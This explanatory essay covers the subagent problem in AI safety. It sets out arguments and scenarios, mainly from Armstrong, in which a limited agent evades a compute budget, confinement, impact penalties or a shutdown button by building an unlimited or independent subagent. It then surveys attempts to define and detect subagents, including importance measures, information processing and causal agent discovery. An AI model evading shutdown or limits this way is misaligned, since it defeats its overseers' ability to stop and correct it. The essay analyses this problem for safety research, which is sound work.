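# Subagents: formal definitions, and their bearing on low-impact and shutdown designs

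## What a subagent is and why a limited agent might build one

In AI safety, a subagent is usually an agent that another agent has built or recruited to carry out its task. Subagents matter because many safety proposals limit one particular AI agent, and any agent it builds may fall outside the limit. Stuart Armstrong gave a simple case in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). A programmer tells an agent to achieve some result X using only a fixed number of computer cycles. The agent uses some of these cycles to write a second program that also pursues X, with no cap on its own cycles. The agent then stops, having kept to its limit, while the second program keeps pursuing X with as much computing as it can get. Limits on energy use have the same gap, and so does confinement. An AI system that may only answer questions from inside a sealed computer could stay there and arrange for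 an unsealed copy of itself to run elsewhere.

From here on, A is the original agent and B is the agent it creates.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a later paper by Armstrong (2020), describes a toy world in which a robot stands on a grid of squares. Each turn it can step to a neighbouring square, handle objects next to it, speak, or do nothing. The robot is the *agent*, which chooses among actions. Doing nothing is also an action, called the *no-op* and written ∅. There is a blue button to the east, and the first time a robot steps onto it, the agent receives a *reward*, a number it is designed to try to increase. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, for instance "step east if the way is clear, otherwise step north".

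Suppose the reward is 1 and each turn of delay multiplies its present value by 0.9. A button four turns away is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The *expected value* of a policy is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a two-turn short cut has a 50% chance of being a dead end with no way back, taking it has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41, so an agent that maximises expected value takes the longer route. The robot can also assemble a second robot from three loose parts lying beside it.

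### Meanings of the word

That second robot is a *created subagent*, which means an agent that exists or acts as it does because another agent built, programmed or recruited it. An employee or subcontractor of A would also count.

A *component subagent* is a part of a larger agent. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes a two-member committee that chooses pizza and changes its order only if both members agree. One member prefers pepperoni to no pepperoni, and the other prefers mushrooms to no mushrooms. The committee therefore keeps whichever of the two toppings it already has. No single ranking of toppings explains its choices, though each member has a ranking of its own.

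People also use the word for an agent that has fewer options than another. In Scott Garrabrant's *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020), someone who commits never to take a certain action has in effect replaced herself with a weaker agent, which is a subagent of the original. The same definition covers a football player within a team. A subagent that an agent creates can easily have more options than its maker, which is what makes it a problem, so "sub" does not imply weakness here.

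In current software, "subagent" has a narrower meaning. Willison's *Subagents* describes a coding agent that dispatches a fresh copy of itself to do part of a job.

### The argument

The cycle budget is one instance of a general argument about created subagents, and the argument has four premises.

1. The reward depends on the result, and it is the same whichever agent brings the result about.
2. The limit refers to A: to A's cycles, A's location, A's off switch.
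3. A can build or recruit B without breaking the limit.
4. B, free of the limit, can be expected to do better than A would under it.

If all of this holds, an agent that maximises expected value builds B because that action scores highest, not because it wishes for freedom. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) says that creating a powerful subagent is in a sense "the ultimate convergent instrumental goal", meaning a step that helps with almost any final goal, much as money does for people.

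One might hope to escape by building agents that do not maximise. A *satisficer* is an agent that is content once its expected value reaches some threshold. With a target of 9 paperclips, it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. Armstrong had argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this gives little protection. Write U for the quantity in question and E for expected value. Then, in general,

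E[U, given an agent that maximises U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U],

because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes takes another. (Armstrong excepts the case where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers.) So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that reaches its target, it can also reach the target by creating a maximiser and leaving the plan to it. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this may be the easier course. An agent that cannot touch its own code could still build the maximiser as a separate machine, as one commenter pointed out.

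The inequality proves a weaker claim than the one in the title. It shows that creating a maximiser is one of the satisficer's acceptable actions, but gives the satisficer no reason to choose it over the others. A commenter named BruceyB described a case where it is the only acceptable action. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she can reach her target only by rewriting herself.

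Sally has this problem because she decides one move at a time. A satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong accepted this and concluded that such an agent already behaves like a maximiser in many situations.

It also matters what the threshold applies to. Armstrong's satisficer applies it to the *expected* number of paperclips, so a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips is good enough, because the expected number is 10. Another commenter proposed capping the paperclips themselves, so that any beyond nine count for nothing. The gamble is then worth almost nothing, and an uncapped maximiser makes a poor replacement because it would take the gamble. But an agent with capped paperclips still maximises a bounded quantity. Armstrong expects it to count its paperclips obsessively, and it can still gain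 from a B that raises its chance of having nine from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

Subagents matter most in practice for shutdown. Armstrong writes in *The subagent problem is really hard* that installing an off button is trivial, and that designers can arrange A's motives so that A lets people press it. But A may already have created subagents to do its task, and switching off A does not stop them. Even if A has a motive to shut itself down, it has no motive to shut down its subagent B. Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* described the same outcome in 2009, with the machine off and its operators facing "an army of its minions and hired help" still at work on the original task. Tyler noted that the prospect of shutdown can itself be a reason to spread work among subcontractors, as insurance. He also saw a dilemma in how far ahead the machine should look. If its goals cover the time after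 the switch-off date, it has reason to leave helpers behind, but if they don't, it has no reason to avoid harms that come to light after that date, such as the effects of its waste products.

### How well the premises hold

Designers could write a reward that depends on who earns it. In the grid world, they could reward A only when A itself stands on the blue button, so B could not earn the reward in its place. B could still clear A's path to the button or carry A there. The change is also unattractive for most tasks, because people do not much mind which program produces the result they want, such as a cure for a disease.

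The programmer could also cap the combined cycles of A and everything A sets in motion. Tyler suggests a similar rule for shutdown, in which the machine treats its minions as part of its own body and switches them off with itself, and also tracks its subcontractors and tells them to stop. Such a rule has to distinguish B from the rest of the world, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can do this. He asks whether a corporation, a seduced human, or a thousand scraps of code that occasionally exchange messages would count as a subagent. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, he adds that an imperfect definition just gives A an excuse to build something the definition doesn't cover. A limit on changes to the world, whoever causes them, avoids the need for a definition, and some impact penalties (terms that subtract from an agent's reward for large effects) work this way.

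The premise that A can build B within the limit is the most doubtful. Armstrong himself says that the trick with the cycle budget works only if A can write the second program within that budget. With a few thousand cycles, it could hardly write a capable one. A commenter on *The subagent problem is really hard* argued that AI research is an attempt by humans to create subagents, that it has proved very hard, and that creating ones that follow human goals is harder still. The commenter concluded that a mind can be powerful and yet unable to make subagents. Armstrong answered that humans would be considerably better at it if they could copy their brains and modify them at will. The commenter then suggested denying an AI system access to its own source code, perhaps by building it into special hardware. Armstrong conceded that this was possible but said that it would add another point of failure,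 that the system might work out a good deal about itself by watching how it runs, and that a world that has built one AI will be full of tools for building others.

Later developments have supported Armstrong's point about copying. In Willison's account, a coding agent starts a subagent the way it calls any other tool, and the main benefit is that the copy's work does not use up the parent's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The designers intended this arrangement and the parent gets a report back, so nothing has escaped control. But as with the cycle budget, the limit applies to each instance, and a second instance brings its own allowance.

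B may not need to be new, or much of an agent. Gunnar Zarncke observed in a comment on the 2016 essay that people make subagents whenever they send someone on an errand. *Soft optimizer*, an entry in the alignment reference work Arbital, points out that even a thermostat forces one part of its surroundings towards a chosen temperature. A might set up any of the many devices between a thermostat and a full subagent to push harder on a result than its own limit allows.

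Where the limit is a penalty on gaining power, A must also build B without triggering the penalty. In his essay *In theory* (2020), Armstrong argues that a superintelligent agent should manage this in most situations, since nobody has proved it impossible. He grants that this step is "where there is the most to criticise", and a missing proof of impossibility is indeed weak evidence that A can do it. He does give explicit constructions for toy worlds, and a more general one that assumes A can build B in a single action.

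Building B is worthwhile only if it saves A time. If A's best route to the blue button under the limit takes n turns, building B takes b turns, and B's unrestricted route takes m turns, then b + m must be less than n. Building B must also improve the chance of success. If A alone would succeed with probability 0.99, the plan to build B must have a higher probability of success, counting the risk of faulty construction. A has little to gain from building B when the task is easy and the limit is generous. A severe limit increases the potential gain but also leaves A with fewer means to build B.

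A might also prefer to keep control of B. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) predicts that highly capable agents will, in most situations, build only subagents over which they retain some control, even if this takes extra resources, because a subagent that A can stop and redirect is more useful to A. This is somewhat reassuring, but the control belongs to A and may end when people switch A off. A also sometimes benefits from giving up control. If a limit applies to what A is *able* to do, B's abilities count as A's while A can direct B, so A must give up at least some control of B to evade the limit.

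### Removing the reason to build

In a comment on Armstrong's 2016 essay, Alex Mennen suspected that it would be much harder to stop a superintelligence from creating subagents than to design controls that give it no incentive to use subagents to subvert them. Armstrong suspected the same, but thought banning subagents was still worth some attention.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced that term for an agent's acceptance of shutdown and correction, gives a reason to side with Mennen. It considers adding penalties to an agent's goal, including one for constructing new agents without shutdown buttons, and finds the approach generally unsatisfactory. In its worked example, a penalty for deception leaves the incentive to deceive in place, so the agent looks for methods that the penalty's definition misses. The same reasoning applies to a penalty for constructing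 agents. The paper considers it a mistake for designers to set off such a search, even if they expect it to fail. But Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their conditions for a safe shutdown button, one of which is that any agents A constructs also obey shutdown commands.

Armstrong (2015) had tried a design of this kind in *Creating a satisficer*. The satisficer should neither effectively help a maximiser of its own goal u nor effectively resist a minimiser of u. A designer agent proposes the satisficer, and a verifier agent can veto it. The designer favours u and opposes a second goal v, but does not yet know what either goal is. The verifier cares almost only about v. The designer will therefore not propose a satisficer that raises v, and the verifier will veto one that lowers v. Since v could be nearly anything, the satisficer has to reach a high value of u while leaving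 almost every other goal about as achievable as before. Unleashing a maximiser would seem to violate that requirement.

A commenter, jessicata, found a loophole. The satisficer could draw a goal at random from a mixture of v's and their opposites, with the odds set so that the expected value of almost every v stays the same, and let an agent pursuing that goal take over the world. Neither the designer nor the verifier would have grounds to object, and the chosen goal would very probably be far from anything humans value.

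## Defining subagents by influence and by information processing

A rule that forbids subagents, or stops them along with A, is only as good as its definition of a subagent. The robot that A assembles on the grid is clearly one, and the corridor it walks along clearly isn't. Armstrong's doubts that anyone can draw this line in general rest on harder cases, and *The subagent problem is really hard* lists six:

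- a corporation, which can pursue a goal for decades although no single member works on the whole of it;
- an employee, who has purposes of her own and serves A's only at work;
- a human whom A has seduced, so that A built no part of him but he now acts as A wishes;
- a thousand pieces of code on different computers, each capable of little, which occasionally communicate;
- a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be conceptual art or a slow computer;
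- an idea that spreads through the human population like a virus and makes everyone its subagent.

Agents and subagents can be hard to recognise by appearance. Armstrong (2015), in *Detecting agents and subagents*, points out that an agent need not have recognisable sensors, actuators and a stored goal. Someone could hide one in the movements of the solar system or in internet traffic, and a searcher would have trouble even saying what to look for.

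Origin does not determine whether B is A's subagent either. B acts as it does because of A, but so, to some degree, does everyone A has ever spoken to. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* compared this to asking who is responsible when Carl, the son of Alice and Bob, breaks a vase. The answer depends on many things, including Carl's age, and people handle such cases with an elaborate web of rules about accountability. The commenter doubted that a short formula could replace those rules in a complicated environment. Another commenter disagreed and called responsibility a "red herring" when the aim is only to measure impact.

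### The boulder question

Armstrong's clearest example uses the same essay's grid world, which also has a red button. Suppose designers penalise A for being able to reach the red button quickly. A builds B and sends it in a straight line that passes beside the button. The penalty counts only what A could do, so A is not penalised. An obvious repair is to count B's abilities as well, since B "could" turn south and press the button.

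Armstrong asks what this "could" means. B might be a robot that has no means of choosing and simply goes straight, or even a boulder that A has set rolling. Nobody can make much sense of "suppose the boulder decided to go south instead". The laws of physics fix both paths, the boulder's through its momentum and the robot's through its program. It is hard to say why the robot's supposed ability to turn should count against A when the boulder's doesn't.

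That A could have written a different program does not distinguish a robot from a boulder, because A could also have pushed the boulder in a different direction. Programs are usually easier to change than the course of a boulder, but A can hardwire B's program, and in Armstrong's construction it has good reason to. A more promising distinction is that robots respond to their circumstances, though a robot built to go straight whatever happens does not. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues, proposes a causal definition of agents based on this kind of response. Under that definition, a system with a frozen policy is generally an agent only together with the process that created it, as a post of the same name explains.

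"What B could do" therefore depends on which facts one holds fixed when imagining B acting differently, and physics does not determine which facts those should be. Some years before the boulder example, Armstrong had proposed two definitions that avoid this problem because neither refers to B's options. One is based on how much B affects the future, and the other on how B uses information.

### Importance as the mark of an agent

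The definition by importance grew out of a proposal for limiting AI systems. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write X for the event that a system is switched on and ¬X for the event that it is not. They take a large set of utility functions, each of which scores possible futures by some standard, and a large set of other facts about the world. For a utility function u′ and a selection S of these facts, they compare two expected values and take the largest difference they can find:

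R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

If R is small, learning whether the system was switched on barely changes the expected value of the future by any of these standards. The formula needs no definition of an agent. It also excludes unforeseeable accidents. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and therefore swings a very close election. The consequences are large, but they were as likely to go one way as the other, so the breakfast does not count as high impact.

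In *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong suggests that importance, which low-impact designs are meant to limit, can be used to detect agents by searching for whatever has the most of it. He takes a slice of space-time around the moment when someone switches on a superintelligent agent, and defines the agent as the part of the slice that would be most valuable to know about, or to change if changes were possible.

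Things are valuable only to someone, so Armstrong imagines an observer that wants only to gather resources. The observer receives every detail of the slice but can pass only a limited amount of information to an active copy of itself, which will then gather resources. The information it chooses to pass on counts as the most important. The message would almost certainly mention any powerful agent, because nearly every agent uses up resources and so competes with the observer. In another version, the observer sends no message but can alter a few bits of the slice, and the test is which bits it prefers to alter.

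Some invented numbers show how the two versions differ. Suppose the active copy could gather 100 units in a world without rivals. With one powerful rival, it gathers 20 if taken by surprise and 60 if warned. Knowing about the rival is then worth 40 units, and removing the rival is worth 80. Knowing tomorrow's weather in Dhaka might be worth a thousandth of a unit, so a short message will leave it out.

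Armstrong then moves the slice forward in time. Importance is concentrated in the period leading up to the powerful agent's creation and peaks when the agent is switched on or, if it began in confinement, when it escapes. After that, a sudden drop in A's importance suggests that A has either failed or created a subagent. If importance appears somewhere else at the same time, A has probably created a subagent.

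If B is a subagent of A, information about the two should also overlap. B's existence is strong evidence that something like A existed earlier, so an observer who already knows about B learns less from hearing about A. If each fact alone provides 40 units of information, the two together might provide 50 rather than 80. The observer could also compare the actual B with a B whose motives were reversed by a "thermodynamic miracle", a physically possible but extremely unlikely accident.

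The version with alterations can distinguish a subagent that A controls from one that it doesn't. Suppose the observer changes A's goal after A has built B. If B takes orders from A, the change redirects both and is worth a great deal. Changing A's goal achieves little if B is independent, because B carries on as before. To escape limits on its ability, A has to give up some control of B, and the independent B would then stand out as a place of high importance that changes to A no longer affect.

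### Powerful things

A commenter on the post objected that Armstrong had defined powerful things and not agents, but added that powerful things are "extremely relevant". The objection is correct. An asteroid on course for Earth would rank near the top of any resource-gatherer's message. On a smaller scale, the boulder also counts if it will crush something valuable, whether or not it could have turned.

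Armstrong had partly conceded this in the post itself, writing that the definition "doesn't exactly identify agents", but that anything it picks out by mistake must also be of great importance. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (September 2015), he described it as a method that "more properly detects influential decisions", which could include creating a subagent.

How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. If it serves as an alarm against catastrophe, a false positive caused by an asteroid does no harm. But designers who want A to shut down all its subagents along with itself also need to find the weak ones, which the definition misses. It ignores the employee on an errand and detects the corporation only once the corporation has become influential. It also misses a head of government whom A has won over, because the politician was already important before A existed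 and so their importance never jumps. The observer could discover the connection only by checking whether a change in A's goal would change what the politician does.

One could accept the gap and argue that weak subagents don't matter. A commenter on *The subagent problem is really hard* argued roughly this, saying that subagents short of superintelligence are much less dangerous without their controller and that banning new superintelligences seems easier than banning all subagents. Armstrong replied that a restricted agent would do best to make its subagent superintelligent, and asked how a ban on new superintelligences would work. He also disliked leaving weak subagents in place, because they could exploit any holes in the definition of "not much influence".

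The scattered code has its importance spread across many places, so Armstrong suggests looking for importance that was once concentrated and then dispersed. An agent might also try to confuse the detector by tying its behaviour to a vast number of unrelated facts, which would make every one of them worth knowing. Armstrong's answer is to recalculate their importance in a world without the agent, where they would be trivia again. He thinks AI systems are at a disadvantage in evading detection, because the arrival of one that will have large effects is bound to be informative. He judged the definition more underspecified than easily hackable. That seems fair, but the recalculation requires removing the agent from the imagined world, which requires already knowing where the agent begins and ends.

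### A scale for importance

A detector also needs a threshold, which Armstrong tried to set by comparison in *Agents detecting agents: counterfactual versus influence* (2015). He argued that even if nobody can define an agent, people who can build a dangerous AI system can probably also build examples of agents and compare A with them.

Armstrong measures a hidden agent's importance by how much it matters to an expansionist agent, which fills all the space it can reach with devices of some kind. The expansionist will either discover the hidden agent, run into unexplained trouble because of it, or never notice it because it is hidden so deeply that it affects nothing. So if the hidden agent matters little to the expansionist, it is almost certainly unimportant. Armstrong uses the expansionist only as a hypothetical, and nobody should build one.

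Call this hypothetical agent M, and let it maximise some utility function v. X is again the event that switches on A, Y is the event that would switch on M, and e is everything known beforehand. In practice the designers would make X nearly certain and Y nearly impossible. Write I(X | Y, e) for the importance of knowing whether X happens, given Y and e. If A is to have little influence, Armstrong wants

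I(Y | X, e) ≫ I(X | Y, e),

so that A matters far less than M would. He also wants

|I(X | Y, e) − I(X | ¬Y, e)| ≈ 0,

so that A matters about equally little whether or not M exists. Without this requirement, an A that hid whenever M was present could pass the comparison and still do as it liked in the real world, where M is absent.

One can estimate the importance of an event W as the difference between E(v | W) and E(v | ¬W), where v is a utility function, but the choice of v matters. An agent that wants staples if X happens and paperclips if it doesn't will find X very important, whatever A does. Armstrong therefore takes the worst case over a wide class of utility functions that don't depend directly on X.

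M sets a lenient standard, since a system could matter far less than an agent that fills the universe and still be dangerous. Armstrong offers two stricter comparisons, a weak maximiser that humans could easily thwart and an ordinary person. Designers could estimate the person's importance from the difference that his or her death would make. Being about as important as one human is an intuitive target for an AI system, though humans vary a good deal in importance.

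The construction depends on eleven assumptions, some of them strong. The agents must be able to predict one another's behaviour, and the class of indifferent utility functions must be definable. A universal measure of importance would help, but Armstrong thinks it "moderately unlikely" that one exists, and he substitutes an idealised superagent with immense computing power that estimates the expected values. He also says that "≫" is ill-defined, and that A might be important in the presence of M for some accidental reason, such as an attempt to destroy it, which would loosen the limit on A everywhere else.

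Most of these difficulties concern measurement, but the scheme also no longer identifies subagents. X is the event of A being switched on, so all its consequences count towards A's importance, whether they come about through a robot, a corporation or a rolling boulder. Nobody has to decide which of these is B. In this respect the scheme resembles the penalties that limit influence without mentioning subagents.

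### Information processing

In 2016 Armstrong tried a definition closer to the ordinary meaning of "agent". Agents take in information and make decisions, so perhaps one can recognise a subagent by how much it does these things.

In his example, an agent, A, wants to own a paperclip that lies behind one of 100 doors. Opening any door permanently seals the other 99. In a few minutes, someone will put A to sleep. A has a simple robot, B, which has a sound recorder and which A can program to open one door and fetch the paperclip. A does not know which door is right, but it knows that the location will be announced a few seconds after it falls asleep.

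B succeeds 1% of the time if it ignores the announcement and goes to a random door, and 100% of the time if it processes the announcement and follows it. An outsider who saw only the results of many trials could tell the two robots apart.

A robot in this example can also have partial information. If it can tell only whether the paperclip is in the lower or upper half of the doors, it has one bit of useful information and succeeds 2% of the time. Each further bit doubles its success rate, so six bits give 64% and seven are enough for certainty.

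The right door is announced only after A can no longer act, so any success above 1% must come from processing in B. If A had known the right door before it slept, it could have done the processing itself by fixing the route in advance, and even a robot that processed no more information than a boulder would have succeeded every time.

Armstrong next puts a human guard in the room, who tries to keep the robot away from every door. With a neutron bomb, B can kill the guard without looking. With a giant cannon, it has to find out where the guard is standing. With neither, it has to negotiate with the guard or deceive him in conversation. Once the guard is out of the way, the problem of the doors is the same as before. Each method requires more information processing than the last, and Armstrong proposes to build a scale by adding guards, varying their competence, and introducing other agents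 with other goals.

The scale needs fixed points at both ends. He suggests setting the top at the case where A moves into the robot and controls it completely, and the bottom at actions prepared in advance, such as the choice of a random door. A subagent would then be anything A leaves behind that scores well above the bottom.

Under this definition, neither the boulder nor a robot hardwired to go straight is a subagent. Both score zero because they use no information that arrives after A has let go of them. A corporation and an employee score high, and so does the pile of rocks if it really computes something that guides what happens next.

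The guard example also exposes a weakness, because a robot with a bomb can be as successful as a persuasive robot while processing less information. Results therefore measure processing only if the robot's equipment is held fixed, and a dangerous device can score close to zero. The definition based on importance has the opposite problem, since it detects the bomb but not the clerk. Humans are also difficult to assess. The seduced man processed just as much information before he met A, so a high score cannot show that he is now working for A. Armstrong ended by saying that the proposal would probably fail "without something more".

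### Four targets of control

The same essay separates four things designers might try to control: whether subagents exist, whether A can create them, how much influence they have, and how independent they are of A. To control existence, Armstrong points to reduced-impact methods, which require that A's actions disrupt nothing or leave no detectable trace. To control creation, he suggests restricting A's outputs to a fixed set too small to build anything with.

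He had been more cautious about reduced impact in 2015, when he wrote in *The subagent problem is really hard* that such methods neither prevent an agent from creating subagents nor require it to destroy them. He made a partial exception for undetectability, which he thought the most promising option, because an agent that must erase all traces of itself presumably has to erase its subagents too. Restricting outputs has a different drawback, since people will act on useful outputs, and a person who acts on A's advice is already one of the hard cases.

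Armstrong calls influence and independence particularly tricky targets. Controlling influence requires a formal measure of importance that matches the informal idea. To control independence, he would use "pre-corriged" methods, which give A a motive to keep its subagents' values in line with its own. If A were then given a goal of dying, all its subagents could die with it, but he adds that nobody has a well-defined version of that goal.

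Another approach would rely on A's sense of identity. Humans have a firm sense of where they end, perhaps because each has one body and cannot easily copy it. Armstrong doubts that an AI system's sense of identity would stay stable without these limits, or that it would stop the system from making subagents. Gunnar Zarncke replied that an AI system needs some notion of identity anyway, to tell its own workings from the rest of the world, and that this notion could include its subagents. He thought the real question was where to draw the line, which again requires a definition.

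### Near misses

A slightly wrong definition of a subagent is worse than most imperfect definitions, because A will look for the gaps. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong's best idea for defining subagents directly was that they are "reactive intelligences with planning abilities". One could detect such planners by imagining large natural events and asking whether they would have their expected effects. For example, a meteor heading for Earth ought to have a large effect on the future, but if a planner is present, it will divert the meteor and the effect will be small.

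He acknowledges that A could respond by building subagents that don't react in the way the definition specifies. The test also assumes that the meteor doesn't carry an agent of its own. Such an agent would respond to what it found on Earth, so the results could be reversed. Ruling this out requires a definition of an agent, which the test was supposed to provide.

Armstrong and Levinstein, discussing their own low-impact proposals, warn that patching each hole as it is found does not end when an idea is safe, "but when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe". If the agent can think of more than its designers can, the design could still be far from safe when they stop patching.

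Armstrong was more pessimistic in a later comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, calling the identification of subagents in general "a very tricky unsolved problem (which I feel is unsolvable)". He was answering a suggestion to penalise A whenever it leaves the last state before a subagent exists, which works only if that state can be identified. The research group Dovetail is still working on a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent and where in the system the agent is. Its page *Defining agents* suggests starting by detecting optimisation, on the grounds that successful agents are optimisers.

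## Causal tests of whether a created system is an agent

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it blocks the pipe perfectly, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

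### Ordinary variables and mechanism variables

The formal version uses *causal graphs*, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second while everything else stays fixed. In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. D is its choice of left or right, X is the square where it ends up, and U is whether it gets a piece of cheese, so the graph is D → X → U. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

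D, X and U are ordinary variables, which the paper calls "object-level". Each has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, that sets how it depends on the variables before it. X̃ is how slippery the ice is, Ũ is how the cheese is distributed, and D̃ is the mouse's rule for choosing. Handing the mouse cheese in a single round changes U, and the mouse can't prepare for it. Moving the cheese to the left in most rounds instead changes Ũ, and a mouse that learns from experience will start going left.

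D̃ thus responds to Ũ, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. D̃ also responds to X̃, because a mouse that slipped three times in four would do better to choose the side it didn't want. The method looks for arrows like these two, which point from something later in the ordinary graph back to the rule for an earlier choice.

### Finding decisions and utilities

The procedure takes a set of variables, already divided into ordinary and mechanism variables, and works through experiments on them.

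1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow if the other responds.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism W̃ to another mechanism Ṽ, cut the effects of W on everything after it. If Ṽ still responds to W̃, then W matters for its own sake and not only for what it leads to.
3. Restore W and cut the effects of V instead. If Ṽ now stops responding, it was responding because of what V could bring about.
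4. Where an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility. Assign decisions and utilities that such arrows connect to the same agent.

The arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes both checks. The arrow from X̃ fails the first check, because a mouse whose position did not affect whether it got the cheese would stop caring about the ice. The procedure therefore correctly identifies the cheese as what the mouse wants and the mouse's position as only a means.

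Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions, including that every agent plays optimally in every situation and that no agent switches between equally good rules without a reason. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also report some that don't exist. Kenton and colleagues qualified their claim in the abstract of the 2023 journal version, saying that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

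### The thermostat and the trained policy

Suppose someone rebuilds a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will keep turning it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so this larger system is an agent.

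The same reasoning explains why a frozen policy generally counts as an agent only together with its training. A policy learned by reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually keeps doing what it did even if its actions start to have different effects, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy.

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In an example from an appendix to *Discovering Agents*, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or incorrect. When the graph includes all three variables, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, they find that a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer, and the algorithm labels the thermometer itself a decision. Kenton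 and colleagues think this is reasonable, since somebody did decide to produce that kind of thermometer. But the decision label moved from the blueprint to the thermometer only because the modeller left the blueprint out of the graph.

### A robot that another agent builds

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss a robot built by an AI agent, so applying their test to one means extrapolating from the thermostat example. In the grid world, A assembles B, writes its program and sends it towards the blue button in the east. Three ordinary variables are enough: the program P, B's movement M and the reward R, with P → M → R. Suppose somebody rewires B's wheels so that the command "east" drives it west.

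If B's program is simply "go east", B keeps giving that command and rolls away from the button, so it is not an agent by itself. If A had known about the wheels before writing the program, it would have written "go west", and if the reward had moved to the red button, A would have sent B there. P is therefore a decision, R is its utility, and M is neither. A and B together are an agent in the same way as the thermostat and its designers.

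If B keeps learning, it can notice that it is getting further from the button and reverse its commands. M then counts as a decision too, and B is an agent without any help from A.

A program can change its policy while its code stays fixed. A planning program, for example, may choose a new route once someone tells it about the wheels. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because someone can tell them about a change. A language model with frozen weights that reads a note about the wheels and steers accordingly would pass for the same reason. The robot that only goes east fails because no information could change its behavior.

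The test and Armstrong's measure of information processing give different results for the robot that listens for the right door. That robot scores near the top of his scale. But if it follows announcements by a fixed rule, it would still reach for the door it had heard even if someone changed the room so that reaching for door 40 opened door 41. It would then fail the test, because it uses new information about where the paperclip is but not about what its own actions do.

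Another difficulty arises if B learns, because A normally builds B to pursue A's own goal. The algorithm groups decisions by the utility they serve, so it would assign P and M to a single agent. *Discovering Agents* reports this kind of error in an "assistance game", where a human and a robot share a utility but only the human observes the preferences behind it. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent, and Kenton and colleagues hope that later work will distinguish the human from the robot.

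Defining B as A's subagent whenever the algorithm mistakenly merges the two would misclassify some cases. The algorithm would also merge two strangers who happened to want the same thing, and it would keep A separate from an employee who does A's work only for her wages.

### Effects without adaptation

Under the causal definition, a rule against creating agents would leave most of the problem of limiting A unsolved, because it would permit fixed programs such as the robot that only goes east. Fixed programs can do a great deal. A computer worm can spread by repeating one routine, and a frozen policy could run a power station or trade shares for years, as long as the world kept working roughly as it did when A made the policy. The rule would also give A a reason to prefer helpers that cannot adapt.

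Designers could instead count the creation process as part of the system, as Kenton and colleagues recommend for detecting goal-directed behaviour. The fixed robot then qualifies as an agent, but so does the boulder. A would have pushed the boulder another way if the terrain had been different, so A and the boulder also form a system that adapts, and the question of how to treat the boulder remains open. Counting the creation process also helps little with shutdown, which has its own causal accounts.

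Everitt suggested a finer distinction in the comments on the post *Discovering Agents*. He wrote that the thermostat "inherits its agency" from the humans who designed it, whereas a "proper agent" is agentic in itself. Humans are proper agents, in his view, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. By this distinction, the fixed robot would have inherited its agency from A, while the learning robot would be a proper agent. Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed.

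Agency of this kind may also be a matter of degree. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a 2023 post, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. If B adapts only when A builds a new version, it resembles the species. If B can plan, it can allow for the rewired wheels before its first step, and is presumably much harder to stop.

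### Carey's objection

The procedure starts from variables that someone has already sorted. Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on the causal analysis of incentives, objected in a comment on *Discovering Agents* that a physical system does not come sorted in this way. To apply the test, one must know what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of the system's influence on the world. The second condition matters because an action can change the policy that produced it only through some trace or expectation of the action's effects.

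Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition brings some conceptual clarity, mainly about how hard it is to identify agents.

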